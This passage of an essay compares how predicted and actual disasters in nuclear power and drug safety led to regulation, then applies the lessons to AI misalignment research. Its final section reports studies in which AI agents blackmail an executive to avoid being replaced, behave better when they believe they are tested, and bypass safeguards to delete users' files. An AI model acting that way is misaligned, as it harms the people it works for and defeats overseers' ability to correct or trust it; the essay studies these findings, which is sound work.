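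In their best-known experiment, they asked 152 people whether each of five consonants, such as K and R, appears more often as the first or the third letter of English words. All five are more common in third place, but words are much easier to think of by their first letter, and 105 of the 152 people chose first place for most of the letters. FORRT's *Availability*, an entry in a catalogue of replications, records a 2016 repeat in which about 2,900 people made the same mistake, with an average effect of half a standard deviation.

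Judging how common consonants are is very different from judging reactor risk, but availability plausibly explains how people saw nuclear power both before and after Three Mile Island. Before the 1979 accident, nobody could recall a core melt at a large American plant, so a risk of one in a million felt about right. Afterwards everybody could recall one, and some people probably overestimated the danger. If this explanation is right, people's fears should follow publicity more closely than data.

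The *identifiable victim effect* is the supposed tendency to do more for a particular person in danger than for the same number of unknown people. In *Sympathy and callousness*, Small, Loewenstein and Slovic (2007) paid people $5 to fill in a survey and then invited them to give some of it to a charity. In one of their experiments, people who read about a seven-year-old girl in Mali gave an average of $2.38, and people who read statistics about hunger in Africa gave $1.14. Those who read both gave $1.43, so adding the statistics seemed to reduce sympathy for the girl.

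FORRT's *Sympathy and callousness* lists one replication of this result, by Maier and colleagues in 2024, which found no effect. Given its margin of error, identifying the victim could explain at most about 0.3% of the variation in responses. The story of the girl in Mali is therefore poor support for any claim about what moves legislatures.

Small and Loewenstein (2003), in *Helping a victim or helping the victim*, tested a narrower version of the idea that is closer to the problem of regulation. They told their subjects nothing personal about the people who needed help. In a laboratory game, subjects were more willing to compensate people who lost money if the losers had already been chosen at random than if they were about to be. The victims in a risk study have never been chosen yet, so if the finding is sound, a forecast is at a disadvantage compared with an accident even when everybody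 believes it.

Neither idea fits the two cases perfectly. Three Mile Island had no identifiable victims of radiation, so sympathy for them cannot explain the response. Thalidomide had thousands of identifiable victims, and Helen Taussig had brought their photographs to America by April 1962, but the bill did not begin to move until three months later. Availability explains that delay better, because most Americans had not yet seen the photographs. But it does not explain why the story reached the front page in July rather than April, which was due to Kefauver's staff.

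Availability also explains little about the content of rules. A frightened public might demand that the NRC close reactors or hire inspectors, but it would not ask for an indicator of a relief valve's true position, which engineers proposed after studying the accident.

### Blame, deadlines and a ready bill

Kingdon studied how issues gain attention inside government by interviewing people who worked on American health and transport policy in the late 1970s. He found that a crisis rarely brings an issue to prominence by itself. It usually has to confirm a worry that people already have. If it does, and a policy window opens, the window soon closes because attention moves on or officials feel they have dealt with the problem.

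That is why it matters to have a bill ready. Kefauver and his opponents had spent more than a year drafting a drug law and bargaining over its wording. If they had started in July 1962, the publicity would probably have faded before Congress had a bill to vote on.

Deadlines matter because, without one, people can always put off acting on a calculation until after another review. The bill would have died at the end of that Congress, and the whole House and a third of the Senate faced elections in November. Carter gave the Kemeny Commission six months to report. No comparable deadline had forced anyone to decide what to do about WASH-1400's findings on small breaks.

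Blame may be the most important of these. Before an accident, an official who leaves a rule alone can point to a disputed probability, and nobody can prove the decision wrong. Afterwards, the same official has to explain why nothing was done, and anyone who blocks a reform risks being blamed for the next accident. Old warnings also count against the people who received them. The commission found that an NRC official had pointed out in January 1978 that operators were likely to make this kind of mistake, and that an engineer at the Tennessee Valley Authority had sent the NRC a similar analysis. Neither warning reached the utilities, and after the accident both were evidence of negligence. A risk study that nobody acts on can likewise have its effect later, once an accident has happened.

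Birkland tested how much the politics of a field matters by comparing earthquakes, hurricanes, oil spills and nuclear accidents. According to the Scholars Strategy Network's *Thomas A. Birkland*, more damage and more news coverage generally went with more attention to the problem, but the politics that followed differed by field. In the publisher's summary of Birkland's *After Disaster* (1997), public outrage at the *Exxon Valdez* oil spill ended a fourteen-year deadlock in Congress over a cleanup law. Three Mile Island had less concrete results, because its effects were intangible and people had already taken sides on nuclear power.

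Congress passed no major law on reactor safety after Three Mile Island, although the Action Plan that followed the accident listed 176 items. Oil on a beach looks the same to everyone, but at Three Mile Island opponents saw a plant out of control and Pigford saw safety systems that had worked, so each side could keep its position.

The political account would be weaker if rules regularly followed accidents without a ready proposal or anyone to push it, and some of the NRC's rules did. In March 1979, there was no draft rule on relief valve indicators that only lacked a supporter. The NRC had the power to order the indicators and a good technical reason to do so, and it didn't need anyone's vote. Kingdon's policy windows seem to matter most where somebody has to assemble a majority.

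It is also easy to see a policy window wherever a law has passed. The Senate's vote of 23 August 1962 is a useful check, because Kefauver's amendment on drug prices failed while the window was open, despite a determined sponsor, a finished text and an attentive public. If an open window and a ready proposal were enough, it would have passed. Blame explains the result better. Senators could expect to be blamed for opposing safer drugs that August, but nobody would connect a vote on patent royalties with deformed babies.

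### No proven deaths, and a disaster mostly abroad

The evidential explanation fits Three Mile Island well. Engineers disagreed about how often reactor cores would fail, so the failure of one was evidence even without proven deaths. This also explains why the NRC's orders followed the details of the accident so closely. Utilities had equally clear evidence of the financial risk, which they could accept even if they did not believe in the cancer deaths. The commission estimated that the accident would cost between $1 billion and $1.86 billion even if the owner could repair the reactor, with most of the money going to replacement electricity.

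The response to the Three Mile Island accident was much larger than the evidence alone would justify. In *An extremely small malfunction ... and then something terrible happened*, Kemeny (1979) marvelled that a minor fault had had repercussions across most of the world. Some of the difference is probably due to availability, the tendency to judge events more likely when examples come easily to mind. The film *The China Syndrome* probably added to this effect. Fear of being blamed for a second accident probably explains some of the rest.

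Evidence explains the efficacy requirement of 1962 much less well, because the thalidomide births were not evidence of whether American drugs worked. Sympathy for the victims explains little more, since few of the children were American. The requirement passed because it was already in the bill, and because opposing the bill had come to look like siding with the makers of thalidomide.

Politics therefore best explains the drug law, while evidence best explains the technical changes to reactors. The difference probably has more to do with who had to be persuaded than with the two disasters. The NRC's engineers could act on a technical finding under powers they already had, while Kefauver needed the votes of senators who had heard his evidence for two and a half years without being persuaded.

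## When did predicted harm bring rules, and when did a real mishap bring none?

Three Mile Island and thalidomide are famous partly because rules followed them, so they are poor evidence that regulation requires a disaster. A historian who works backwards from a law can usually find a shocking event before it. To learn how often shocking events or predictions of harm lead to laws, a historian would have to start with the events and predictions, including forgotten ones, and check what followed.

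Looking back from rules to their causes can be misleading, as an invented example shows. Suppose that in some industry 100 mishaps lead to ten new rules, and 100 risk studies also lead to ten. Newspapers report the rules that follow a mishap, and historians write about nine of them. The rules that follow a study appear in an official register, and historians write about two. Someone who reads about these eleven rules would conclude that mishaps matter far more than studies, although both led to rules equally often.

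Real histories are open to the same bias. Walker writes in his preface that he had planned a full history of nuclear regulation in the 1970s, ending with a chapter or two on Three Mile Island. The accident became the book's main subject, and he admits that other major issues of the decade were "necessarily shortchanged". AI Impacts' catalogue of warning signs has twelve entries, ten of which record some change in policy or practice. But it lists events that people used to promote policies, so it omits any that nobody used that way.

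The table adds less famous cases from the same two industries, along with the accident at Fukushima.

| Group | Case | What followed | Delay |
|---|---|---|---|
| Predicted harm, then rules | Failed tests of emergency cooling, 1970–71 | AEC criteria, December 1973 | About 3 years |
| Predicted harm, then rules | Loss of all AC power, identified in WASH-1400, 1975 | NRC rule, 1988 | 13 years |
| Predicted harm, no adequate action | Tsunami estimate for Fukushima Daiichi, 2008 | Further study | No protection when the tsunami came, nearly 3 years later |
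| Real mishap, no rules | Injuries from dinitrophenol, a slimming drug, 1930s | Nothing until the 1938 drug law | Several years |
| Real mishap, no rules | Stuck valve at Davis-Besse, September 1977 | Internal memos | No rule when Three Mile Island failed, 18 months later |
| Actual harm, then rules | Sulfanilamide deaths, 1937 | US drug law, June 1938 | About 8 months |
| Actual harm, then rules | Browns Ferry fire, March 1975 | Guidance in 1976, binding rule in November 1980 | 5 years 8 months to the rule |
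| Actual harm, then rules | Thalidomide in Britain, withdrawn in late 1961 | Voluntary committee in 1963, statute in October 1968 | Nearly 7 years to the statute |
| Actual harm, then rules | Vioxx, withdrawn in September 2004 | US law, September 2007 | 3 years |
| Actual harm, then rules | Fukushima accident, March 2011 | New Japanese safety standards, July 2013 | 2 years 4 months |

### Emergency cooling

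The AEC's criteria for emergency cooling are the clearest case of a prediction that led to a binding rule without an accident. In late 1970 and early 1971, engineers at the AEC's test site in Idaho simulated a broken pipe on a tiny, electrically heated model of a reactor and turned on its emergency cooling. Most of the water escaped through the break without reaching the core. The model differed from a real reactor in important ways besides its size, so the AEC could fairly argue that the tests proved little, but nobody had tested a full-sized system either.

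The AEC issued interim criteria in June 1971. Environmental groups that were already contesting individual plants' licences began to raise emergency cooling in one case after another. To stop the issue from holding up every licence, the AEC moved it to a single national hearing, which Bartel calls contentious. The hearing opened in January 1972, continued into 1973 and produced more than 20,000 pages of transcript. Some of the most damaging testimony came from engineers at the AEC's own laboratories, who said they were not confident in the interim criteria.

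The final criteria lowered the maximum temperature allowed for the fuel's metal cladding in an accident from 2,300 to 2,200 degrees Fahrenheit. They also limited how much the cladding could oxidise and required companies to use specified pessimistic assumptions in their calculations. The Union of Concerned Scientists, which had led the technical challenge, still thought the criteria inadequate.

Critics got this far because they had a legal right to object to licences, and every month of delay cost the utilities money. Readers of WASH-1400 had no similar way to press for action on small breaks.

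### Station blackout

A *station blackout* is the loss of all alternating-current power at a plant, from both the grid and the plant's emergency generators. Most of the pumps stop, and operators have to cool the core with steam-driven equipment and batteries until power returns. The 1988 rule required each plant to show that it could get through a blackout of a set length, commonly four or eight hours.

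There is good evidence that the NRC would have acted on station blackout, the loss of all AC power, without Three Mile Island. In January 1979, two months before the accident, it included station blackout in a list of unresolved safety issues for Congress. The content of the station blackout rule is also a poor match for the accident, because Three Mile Island never lost all its AC power.

The opposing argument is that the accident made the NRC better able to complete the rule on blackouts. The NRC did not issue a work plan on blackouts until July 1980. By the time it wrote the rule, its own procedures required it to show that a new demand on existing plants would improve safety enough to justify the cost. It showed this with risk calculations, and it had far more staff and data for them because of the accident. Before the accident, NRC staff had used WASH-1400's numbers to conclude that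 a related loss of power required no change to any licence.

Some rule on blackouts would probably have come anyway, though perhaps a weaker one, because diesel generators kept failing in ordinary operation and gave the staff reasons to revisit the subject. It is harder to say whether the rule would have come later, because the 176 items of the Action Plan also competed for the same engineers.

### The tsunami estimates at Fukushima

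A station blackout caused three reactors at Fukushima Daiichi in Japan to melt down in March 2011. Under Japanese guidelines, designers had not needed to plan for a long blackout, on the assumption that power would soon be restored.

The Tokyo Electric Power Company (TEPCO), which owned the plant, originally designed it for a tsunami of 3.1 metres, the height that waves from a 1960 earthquake in Chile had reached nearby. In 2002 TEPCO raised the figure to 5.7 metres, using a new method from the Japan Society of Civil Engineers. That July a government panel of seismologists warned that a large tsunami could start anywhere along the Japan Trench, including off Fukushima, where there was no clear record of one.

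In 2008 TEPCO modelled an earthquake of this kind. The simulated tsunami reached 15.7 metres at the southern end of the site, where the ground around the first four reactors was only 10 metres above the sea. Another calculation that year, based on a tsunami in the year 869, gave about 9 metres, which would still have flooded the seawater pumps at 4 metres.

TEPCO's managers asked the civil engineers' society to study the method further. The company told the regulator about the 15.7-metre figure on 7 March 2011. Four days later a tsunami about 13 metres high reached the plant and flooded parts of the site to 14 or 15 metres.

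The warning seems more convincing now than it did in 2008. Seismologists disagreed about the 2002 forecast, and the government's disaster planners had left it out of their work. A Tokyo court acquitted three former TEPCO executives of criminal negligence in 2019. In 2022 Japan's Supreme Court found that the state was not liable, because a sea wall built to the 2008 estimate would probably not have stopped the actual tsunami, which was larger.

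The Supreme Court may be right about the wall, but watertight doors or a generator on higher ground would have cost much less and did not require anyone to believe the exact figure. Farther down the coast, the operator of the Tokai plant raised the wall around its seawater pumps from 4.9 to 6.1 metres after the local prefecture published its own tsunami estimate in 2007. The 2011 tsunami reached about 5.4 metres there. The work was not quite finished and one pump flooded, but two of the three emergency generators kept running.

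The Tokai estimate was public, came from outside the company, and required a fairly small wall. TEPCO produced the Fukushima estimate itself and kept it largely private, and acting on it would have meant paying for a much larger project.

### A missing relay at Davis-Besse

On 24 September 1977 the relief valve at Davis-Besse stuck open because a relay was missing from its control circuit, according to the NRC's catalogue entry. Pressure in the reactor's cooling loop fell from 2,255 to 875 pounds per square inch in about 21 minutes, another NRC record shows. The reactor was at 9.5% power and not yet producing electricity.

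Mike Derivan, the shift supervisor that night, later wrote in *TMI Operators Took Actions They Were Trained to Take* that the event started almost exactly as the Three Mile Island accident did. His crew closed a second valve behind the stuck one after about twenty minutes. The Three Mile Island crew took more than two hours to do the same, and their reactor had been running near full power.

People at Babcock & Wilcox, the manufacturer, saw the problem. On 1 November 1977 Joe Kelly, an engineer there, suggested in a memo that the company should perhaps tell its other customers. According to Devanney's *A Little Background*, a critical account that draws on Derivan, someone in the separate department that handled procedures and operator training replied sarcastically that the operators had done the right thing, since everything had turned out well.

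In February 1978 Bert Dunn, who ran the company's emergency cooling analysis, sent a stronger memo warning of probable fuel damage at full power. He later testified that his group had first modelled small breaks in detail in the early 1970s, around the time of its general analysis of emergency cooling. But the training department worried that his advice might fill the whole cooling loop with water, and it passed the question to another group. The department was still waiting for an answer when the reactor core at Three Mile Island partially melted.

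This could happen without anyone at the company denying the danger, because the people who understood it did not write the instructions and no customer or regulator was pressing for an answer.

### The fire at Browns Ferry

The fire at Browns Ferry in Alabama also hurt nobody outside the plant, but it did lead to rules. On 22 March 1975, a worker using a candle to check for air leaks around cables set fire to the foam that sealed the gaps. The fire burned for about seven hours, damaged more than 1,600 cables and disabled one reactor's emergency cooling. Operators used pumps designed for other purposes to keep the core covered with water.

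The NRC investigated and issued new guidance in 1976. Many utilities accepted most of it but disputed some points, which the NRC settled with a binding rule in November 1980. The rule required plants to keep duplicate safety equipment far enough apart, or behind good enough barriers, for one set to survive a fire. Its content closely matches the accident, but its timing is less clear evidence of the accident's influence, because it came twenty months after Three Mile Island, when the NRC was in a much better position to overrule utilities.

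Browns Ferry and Davis-Besse both had real malfunctions that caused no radiation injuries. The one at Davis-Besse more closely resembled the next accident, but it was easier to overlook because the plant recovered in under half an hour. The fire at Browns Ferry lasted seven hours and shut two reactors for more than a year, which made it impossible to ignore.

### How much did the sulfanilamide deaths explain?

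The Elixir Sulfanilamide poisonings of 1937 appear to be the simplest case of a disaster that led to a law. *Elixirs, diluents, and the passage of the 1938 Federal Food, Drug* (1995) reports 105 deaths and describes the 1938 act as Congress's response to them.

The deaths exposed a weak law. *Taste of Raspberries, Taste of Death* (Ballentine, 1981) recounts that almost all of the FDA's 239 inspectors and chemists joined the search for the drug and recovered more than 234 of the 240 gallons. They could seize it only because it was called an "elixir", which was supposed to contain alcohol, and it contained none. If the company had called it a "solution", the FDA would have had no legal grounds to act.

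*Policy Tragedy and the Emergence of Regulation*, by Daniel Carpenter and Gisela Sin, is about this law. It starts from what they call the tragedy narrative of regulation, in which a dramatic event causes a public outcry that pushes politicians to act. A competing account, capture theory, holds that industries shape regulation for their own benefit.

Carpenter's later history, *Reputation and Power*, gives officials the credit, as it does for the 1962 law. *Power to the People or to the Professionals* (Melnick, 2011) summarises the book as arguing that the FDA "consciously and cleverly" used the poisonings to move a stalled bill and gain powers it had long wanted.

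The publicity supports Carpenter. Early press reports treated the poisonings as a story about black patients in the South with venereal disease, according to Reason's *The Conquering Bureaucracy*, another review of the book. That changed when Henry Wallace, the Secretary of Agriculture, chose to distribute photographs of a six-year-old white girl who had died after taking the drug for a sore throat. Reason calls the early picture of the victims inaccurate, but Melnick writes that black men with venereal disease were by far the most numerous victims. Ballentine's statement that many of the victims were children with sore throats fits Reason's version better.

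David Cavers, a law professor who had helped draft the original bill, wrote soon after the events in *The Food, Drug, and Cosmetic Act of 1938* that there was "seldom reason to doubt that some new law would be passed". He admits to being a biased judge. The Senate had passed versions in 1935 and in March 1937, and the House had passed one in 1936. Even the industry expected a law and concentrated on weakening it. FDLI's *Commemorating the 80th anniversary of the Passage of the 1938 Food, Drug* (2018), however, says it is hard to know when the law would have passed without public support, or whether it would have passed at all.

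But Cavers saw very little public support. In five years *The New York Times* seems to have put the bill on its front page only once, because of a disturbance in the Senate galleries. Five months after the act passed, consumer groups were still writing to the FDA to ask what had happened to the bill. This fits poorly with the tragedy narrative, which depends on a public outcry. Newspapers and radio had warned people about the poison, but apparently few connected it with the bill in Congress.

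The deaths had a much clearer effect on what the law required. Cavers thought the disaster could well have happened even if Congress had passed one of the earlier bills, because none of them made companies show that a new drug was safe before selling it. The 1933 drafters had kept the existing system, in which the FDA looked for violations after a drug was on sale. Cavers believed anything like licensing would have been politically impossible. Soon after the deaths, the bill's sponsor, Senator Royal Copeland, introduced a separate measure to require safety clearance for new drugs. The Senate passed it in May 1938 without debate, and a similar provision went into the main act.

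Carpenter's account therefore needs a small correction, at least for this provision. Officials may have wanted the power for years, but they had not put it in a bill, and the deaths made it possible to ask for it. Congress created a general system of clearance, rather than just banning one solvent, because of how officials used that opportunity.

Even after the deaths, the reformers failed to win another of their main aims, FDA control of drug advertising. In January 1938, about three months after the poisonings, the House gave that control to the Federal Trade Commission, which the reformers considered too lenient, and refused to add fines for false advertisements. By March the FDA's supporters had lost the issue completely. Kefauver's drug-price amendment failed in much the same way in 1962.

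Another drug, dinitrophenol, had killed people earlier in the decade. Walter Campbell, who led the FDA, pointed out in 1937 that it had caused many deaths and cases of blindness and was still causing them. This harm had built up over several years without leading to a law. The elixir deaths, by contrast, all occurred within about two months and came from one company's product.

### Slow laws after large harms

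Britain had several hundred thalidomide births, against 17 in the United States, but took nearly seven years to pass a statute. It had no equivalent of Kefauver's bill. British officials had worried in the 1950s about the cost of new medicines to the National Health Service, as *Phenylbutazone (Bute, PBZ, EPZ)* describes, but they avoided price controls that might harm relations with a major exporting industry.

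In 1963 the government set up a Committee on Safety of Drugs, which had no legal powers. Companies agreed to send it their new drugs and not to sell them without its approval, and doctors reported suspected side effects on yellow cards. The companies generally kept to the agreement, so practice changed within about two years of the disaster. The voluntary scheme may also have delayed legislation by making it less urgent. The Medicines Act of 1968 replaced the agreement with compulsory licensing.

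Vioxx was a popular painkiller that Merck withdrew in September 2004, after a trial showed that it raised the risk of heart attacks and strokes. David Graham, an FDA epidemiologist, and colleagues later estimated that it had caused between 88,000 and 140,000 extra cases of serious heart disease in the United States. Even the lower figure is about 5,000 times the number of American babies born with defects caused by thalidomide. Congress took three years to respond. Heart attacks are common, so nobody could tell which users' heart attacks Vioxx had caused.

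The FDA's organisation had not helped. Clinical pharmacologists, who judged new drugs, dominated the agency. Melnick, citing Carpenter's book, reports that they paid less attention to drugs already on sale and were reluctant to admit mistakes. The epidemiologists who monitored those drugs had lower standing. A Hoover Institution article critical of drug regulation lists a 2007 Senate bill that would have given the drug safety office more money and independence. The law that Congress passed let the FDA order safety studies and label changes after approval. Its date had as much to do with money as with Vioxx, because the FDA's authority to collect fees from drug companies was due to expire on 30 September 2007, three days after President Bush signed the law.

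### What separates the groups

The amount of harm is a poor guide to whether rules followed or how quickly. Vioxx probably injured more Americans than all the other cases combined and led to a law in three years, while Elixir Sulfanilamide killed 105 people and led to one in eight months. Regulators tightened the rules on emergency cooling in reactors even though no one had been injured.

Whether rules followed is easier to predict from who had the evidence and who could demand an answer. Opponents of nuclear power could use the licensing process to make the AEC respond on emergency cooling. TEPCO's estimate and the Babcock & Wilcox memos stayed mostly inside companies that would have had to pay for repairs or admit a fault. WASH-1400's finding on small breaks, by contrast, was public from the start, but nobody with power over the NRC was pressing the point.

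How quickly a statute passes seems to depend on whether a bill was already close to passing. Congress had such a bill in 1937 and in 1962, and passed a law within a year of each disaster becoming known. Britain had to start almost from nothing and took longer. The 2007 law suggests that a fixed deadline can also help speed up legislation. Regulators with existing powers do not need a bill, but they can still take many years to make a rule binding, as they did with fire protection and station blackout.

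These three explanations fit fairly well, but with so few cases, three explanations will nearly always fit something. Adding Three Mile Island, the American response to thalidomide, and WASH-1400's warning about small breaks makes thirteen cases. Rules followed two of the four predictions and seven of the nine real mishaps. If predictions and mishaps were equally likely to lead to rules, chance alone would produce a gap at least this large in favour of mishaps about one time in three. Some of the cases are also connected, such as Davis-Besse and Three Mile Island, so they provide less evidence than thirteen independent cases would.

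Emergency cooling shows that regulators sometimes act before an accident, and Davis-Besse shows that a real equipment failure doesn't always make them act. These cases don't show how often either happens, because they too are cases that somebody thought worth writing about. Minarick and Kukielka's list of reactor mishaps has 169 events. If as many as ten of those led to a rule, the rate for real mishaps would be about 6%, compared with 78% in the sample of thirteen. Nobody seems to have made a similar list of risk studies, and most of those probably led to no rules either.

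## What do these cases predict for misalignment research without victims?

Laboratory research on misalignment predicts harm, as WASH-1400 and the tsunami estimate for Fukushima did. How far the older cases apply depends on what the misalignment studies measured.

### Blackmail at a fictional company

Anthropic, which makes the Claude models, published the best-known study, *Agentic misalignment*, in June 2025. Its researchers tested 16 models from several developers. Nobody had trained these models to misbehave, so they were not model organisms.

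In the main experiment, each model played Alex, an assistant that could read a company's email and send messages without approval. Its instructions were to serve American interests. It could learn from the emails that the company was adopting a more global outlook, that an executive named Kyle would replace Alex that afternoon with a model that shared this outlook, and that Kyle was having an affair. Other emails ruled out harmless ways to prevent the replacement, since colleagues had already failed to change Kyle's mind and the rest of the board was out of reach.

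The researchers ran each model 100 times. Claude Opus 4 and Google's Gemini 2.5 Flash used the affair to blackmail Kyle in 96 runs, OpenAI's GPT-4.1 in 80 and its GPT-4o in 15. Meta's Llama 4 Maverick never did so with this prompt. When explicitly instructed not to use personal affairs as leverage, Claude Opus 4 still blackmailed him in 37% of runs.

The study also included a control with neither the threat of replacement nor the conflict over goals, in which no model blackmailed anyone. With the threat alone, Claude Opus 4 still resorted to blackmail in 86% of runs, but GPT-4.1's rate fell from 80% to zero. The threat and the conflict evidently caused the behaviour, though their relative importance varied by model.

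This shows that leading models in 2025 could resort to blackmail without being instructed to, but not how often they would in ordinary use. That frequency is the chance that a model meets such a situation, multiplied by the chance that it then resorts to blackmail. The experiment measured only the second number, for one situation. Suppose AI agents perform a billion tasks a year and all behave as Claude Opus 4 did. If one task in a million resembles the test, they will make about 960 blackmail attempts a year. If one in a billion does, they will make about one. The clean control runs don't establish the frequency either, because a model that never misbehaves in 100 runs could still have a true misbehavior rate of up to about 3%.

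The measured rates may be too high because the researchers repeatedly revised the prompts to make two Claude models misbehave more often. They also warn that placing the affair next to the replacement plan may have prompted models to use the affair. At the time, Anthropic knew of no such misbehavior in real use.

The rates may also be too low, because models may behave better when they recognise a test. In another experiment, the researchers told Claude Opus 4 to decide first whether it was in a test or in real use. It blackmailed in 55.1% of the runs it classified as real and 6.5% of those it classified as tests. It classified only about a fifth of the 500 runs as real, so its overall rate was between 16% and 30%, depending on how the runs where it gave no answer are counted. However, a model's written reasoning may not reflect how it reached its decision.

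### Simulated markets and real users

*Emergent Misaligned Communication in Long-Horizon Multi-Agent LLM Commerce* (August 2026) comes closer to measuring a frequency. It simulated AI agents that ran competing businesses and emailed one another. Judges classified 12.58% of 2,583 emails as misaligned, most often because they contained false statements of fact, and all 20 simulations produced misaligned emails. But this is the rate in a simulated market, and a dishonest owner might have wanted the agent to tell some of those lies. The agent would then have been dishonest but not misaligned in the sense used here.

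Evidence from real use is growing, but it is hard to calculate a rate from it. Shaffer Shane, Mylius and Hobbs (2026), in *Scheming in the wild*, searched conversations with AI systems that people had posted on X. In posts from October 2025 to March 2026, they found 698 incidents of scheming (covertly pursuing misaligned aims) or related behaviour, such as coding agents that got around safeguards and deleted important files. None was catastrophic. The monthly count rose 4.9-fold, while posts discussing scheming rose only 1.7-fold, so growing interest probably doesn't explain the whole increase.

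Some of these incidents were near misses or small accidents, and people who lost files were victims, though the harm was minor. But users post surprising behaviour more readily than uneventful sessions, so dividing 698 by the 183,420 transcripts searched would not give a meaningful rate. *How Coding Agents Fail Their Users* (2026) instead searches 20,574 real coding sessions for moments when the developer objected to what the agent had done. These records are also incomplete, because an agent can make edits that don't appear in the chat log.

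In *Assessing the Empirical Evidence for Loss of Control from Agentic General-Purpose AI*, Uuk, Koivula and colleagues (2026) graded 19 studies of the abilities and tendencies that could let an AI system escape human control. They judged loss of control "weakly plausible", which is a grade for the evidence, not a probability. None of the studies scored highly on whether its findings would carry over to real use. They add that experiments on the most dangerous abilities may never be able to achieve this responsibly. Nuclear engineers had a similar difficulty, because they could not melt the core of a working power plant to check an event tree.

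*Lessons from a Chimp* (Summerfield, Luettgau and colleagues, 2025), a more critical paper from the UK's AI Security Institute, compares research on scheming with attempts in the 1960s and 1970s to teach apes language. That field collapsed after the psychologist Herb Terrace studied his recordings and found that trainers had been unconsciously prompting his chimpanzee's signs. The paper criticizes AI researchers for relying on anecdotes, often lacking proper controls, and treating evidence that a model *can* do something as evidence that it tends to. Anthropic's study had controls, but the last criticism still applies to its headline figure, because revising a prompt until a model misbehaves shows mainly that the model can misbehave.

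### How the evidence compares with WASH-1400

| | WASH-1400 | Anthropic's blackmail study |
|---|---|---|
| Sponsor | The AEC, which promoted nuclear power, and then the NRC | A company that sells some of the models it tested |
| Headline | Reactors are as unlikely as meteorites to kill 1,000 people | Models resort to blackmail in up to 96% of runs |
| Uncertainty | A factor of five either way on probabilities, which reviewers found far too narrow | Caveats in words, with no margin of error for real use |
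| Frequency | One core melt per 20,000 reactor-years | None |
| Who can check it | Specialists, with difficulty | Anyone with the published code and access to the models |

The AEC wanted a reassuring answer, but Anthropic's interest is less clear. Its own model tied for the highest blackmail rate, which is bad publicity, and people tend to believe a company that admits a fault. But Anthropic also presents itself as an unusually careful developer, and a warning about everybody's models supports that image.

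Both headlines left out important qualifications, though the full headline of Nolan (2025), *Leading AI models show up to 96% blackmail rate*, a news report for *Fortune*, did mention that the models' goals or existence were under threat. The legal scholar Peter Salib wrote that essentially every model tested was willing to attempt blackmail, espionage "and even murder". But the results for the simulated killing cover only ten models, one of which never carried it out. Anthropic itself called that scenario extremely contrived and wrote that current systems are "generally not eager to cause harm".

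WASH-1400's misleading summary was part of the official report. Harold Lewis told the NRC that the summary read as a public statement that reactors were safe. In staff instructions enclosed with Hendrie's January 1979 letter, the agency ordered that future copies of the study go out only with the critical review attached. Anthropic cannot control newspaper headlines in this way.

WASH-1400 also claimed more certainty about what it had covered than Anthropic does. The NRC's summary said the team was unlikely to have overlooked an accident that would significantly change the risk, while Anthropic says it may not have found every cause of the behaviour. Chance variation over 100 runs puts Claude Opus 4's 96% rate between about 90% and 98%. Changing the scenario can have a much larger effect, taking GPT-4.1's rate from 80% to zero.

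Outsiders can check the AI study much more easily, but their results may soon be out of date because developers can retrain or replace a model after a study is published, while a reactor stays much the same. *Narration-of-Thought* (2026) repeated the blackmail and espionage scenarios about a year later. The models it tested refused to cooperate, although some responses reached their length limit before the refusal was complete. Developers may have fixed the underlying problem, or the models may have learned to avoid a famous scenario. The paper concludes that a real test would need harder and less public scenarios.

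### A warning instead of a reassurance

Officials could leave the rules alone and still act consistently with WASH-1400's headline finding, but an official who did so after a misalignment study would be ignoring a warning. In this respect, misalignment research is closer to Kefauver's hearings than to WASH-1400.

The reversal also affects what we can learn from later experience. Three Mile Island was mixed evidence about WASH-1400, but a real case of blackmail by an AI agent would unambiguously support Anthropic's warning. A year without such a case would hardly count against it, because the study doesn't estimate how often blackmail would occur. A sceptic can fairly complain that no number of years without an incident could disprove the claim that something *can* happen. Such a claim also does little to help a regulator decide whether a rule is worth its cost.

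### Four predictions

The nuclear and drug cases suggest four predictions about AI policy. The table gives an observation that would refute each one.

| Prediction | Cases behind it | What would refute it |
|---|---|---|
| 1. Laboratory findings alone lead to hearings and disclosure duties, but not to binding limits | WASH-1400 on small breaks; Kefauver's hearings | Before a serious accident, a government sets an enforceable limit on training, releasing or using models, mainly because of laboratory findings of misalignment |
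| 2. After an accident, most of the rules adopted come from earlier drafts, so earlier research shapes their content | The efficacy requirement; emergency planning zones | Most of the main provisions adopted within two years had no detailed proposal before the accident |
| 3. A regulator with existing powers acts quickly; where there is none, a quick law needs a waiting bill | The NRC after Three Mile Island; thalidomide in the United States and Britain | A regulator with clear authority orders nothing within a year of a serious accident, or a legislature with no bill pending passes a law within a year |
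| 4. Policymakers discount findings that are overconfident or come from an interested party until an accident fits them | WASH-1400 before and after Three Mile Island | A government bases a binding rule on such a finding without a fitting accident, or keeps ignoring the finding after one |

The AEC's rules on emergency cooling are an exception to the first prediction, because opponents who could delay reactor licences forced the AEC to address the issue. If critics of AI gained a similar power to delay the release of a model, laboratory findings might be enough to lead to binding limits. There is also less historical support for expecting disclosure duties than for expecting hearings. The case for expecting disclosure duties rests mostly on the reasoning that publishing information costs companies less than obeying a limit, so they resist it less.

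The second prediction will be hard to test fairly, because people have published so many proposals for regulating AI that almost any rule will resemble one of them. A rule should count as a match only if it uses the same mechanism as the proposal. *AI threats to national security can be countered through an incident regime* (Ortega, 2025) is specific enough to serve as an example. Under its proposal, a developer would have to write a structured argument, before releasing an advanced model, that the model did not endanger national security. Any later event that weakened a claim in that argument would count as an incident, and the developer would have to report it to a government agency within 24 hours. The agency could investigate and require changes at all the relevant companies.

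A law with those features would support the first half of the second prediction. But misalignment research might not have shaped the law's content, since Ortega modelled the scheme on rules for nuclear power, aviation and dangerous biological research. The 1938 drug law is also a counterexample, because its rule on safety clearance was not in the reform bill before the sulfanilamide deaths.

In the third prediction, "quickly" has to refer to the first binding order. The NRC issued orders within months of Three Mile Island, but its binding rule on fires took years. With AI, the speed of the response may depend largely on whether an agency already has authority over the product involved. An agency that already regulates medical devices could act if software in one injured patients. But if a general-purpose agent damaged many companies' computers at once, it might be unclear who had the power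 to act.

The fourth prediction has the least support, because it rests on WASH-1400 alone, and even in that case the NRC itself did not discount the study until after the Lewis review. The accident also has to match the study's finding. An AI accident with an unrelated cause, such as a simple programming mistake, would lend little support to Anthropic's blackmail study.

### Would a warning shot bring action?

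People who worry about AI disagree about whether an accident would lead to much regulation. *Yes, AI research will be substantially curtailed*, an online essay, argues that a major disaster would bring severe restrictions. Its main example is Three Mile Island, which it says led to rules so strict that new plants became unaffordable. It argues that COVID-19 prompted less reform because people saw the pandemic as a natural event, whereas they could blame a company for an AI disaster.

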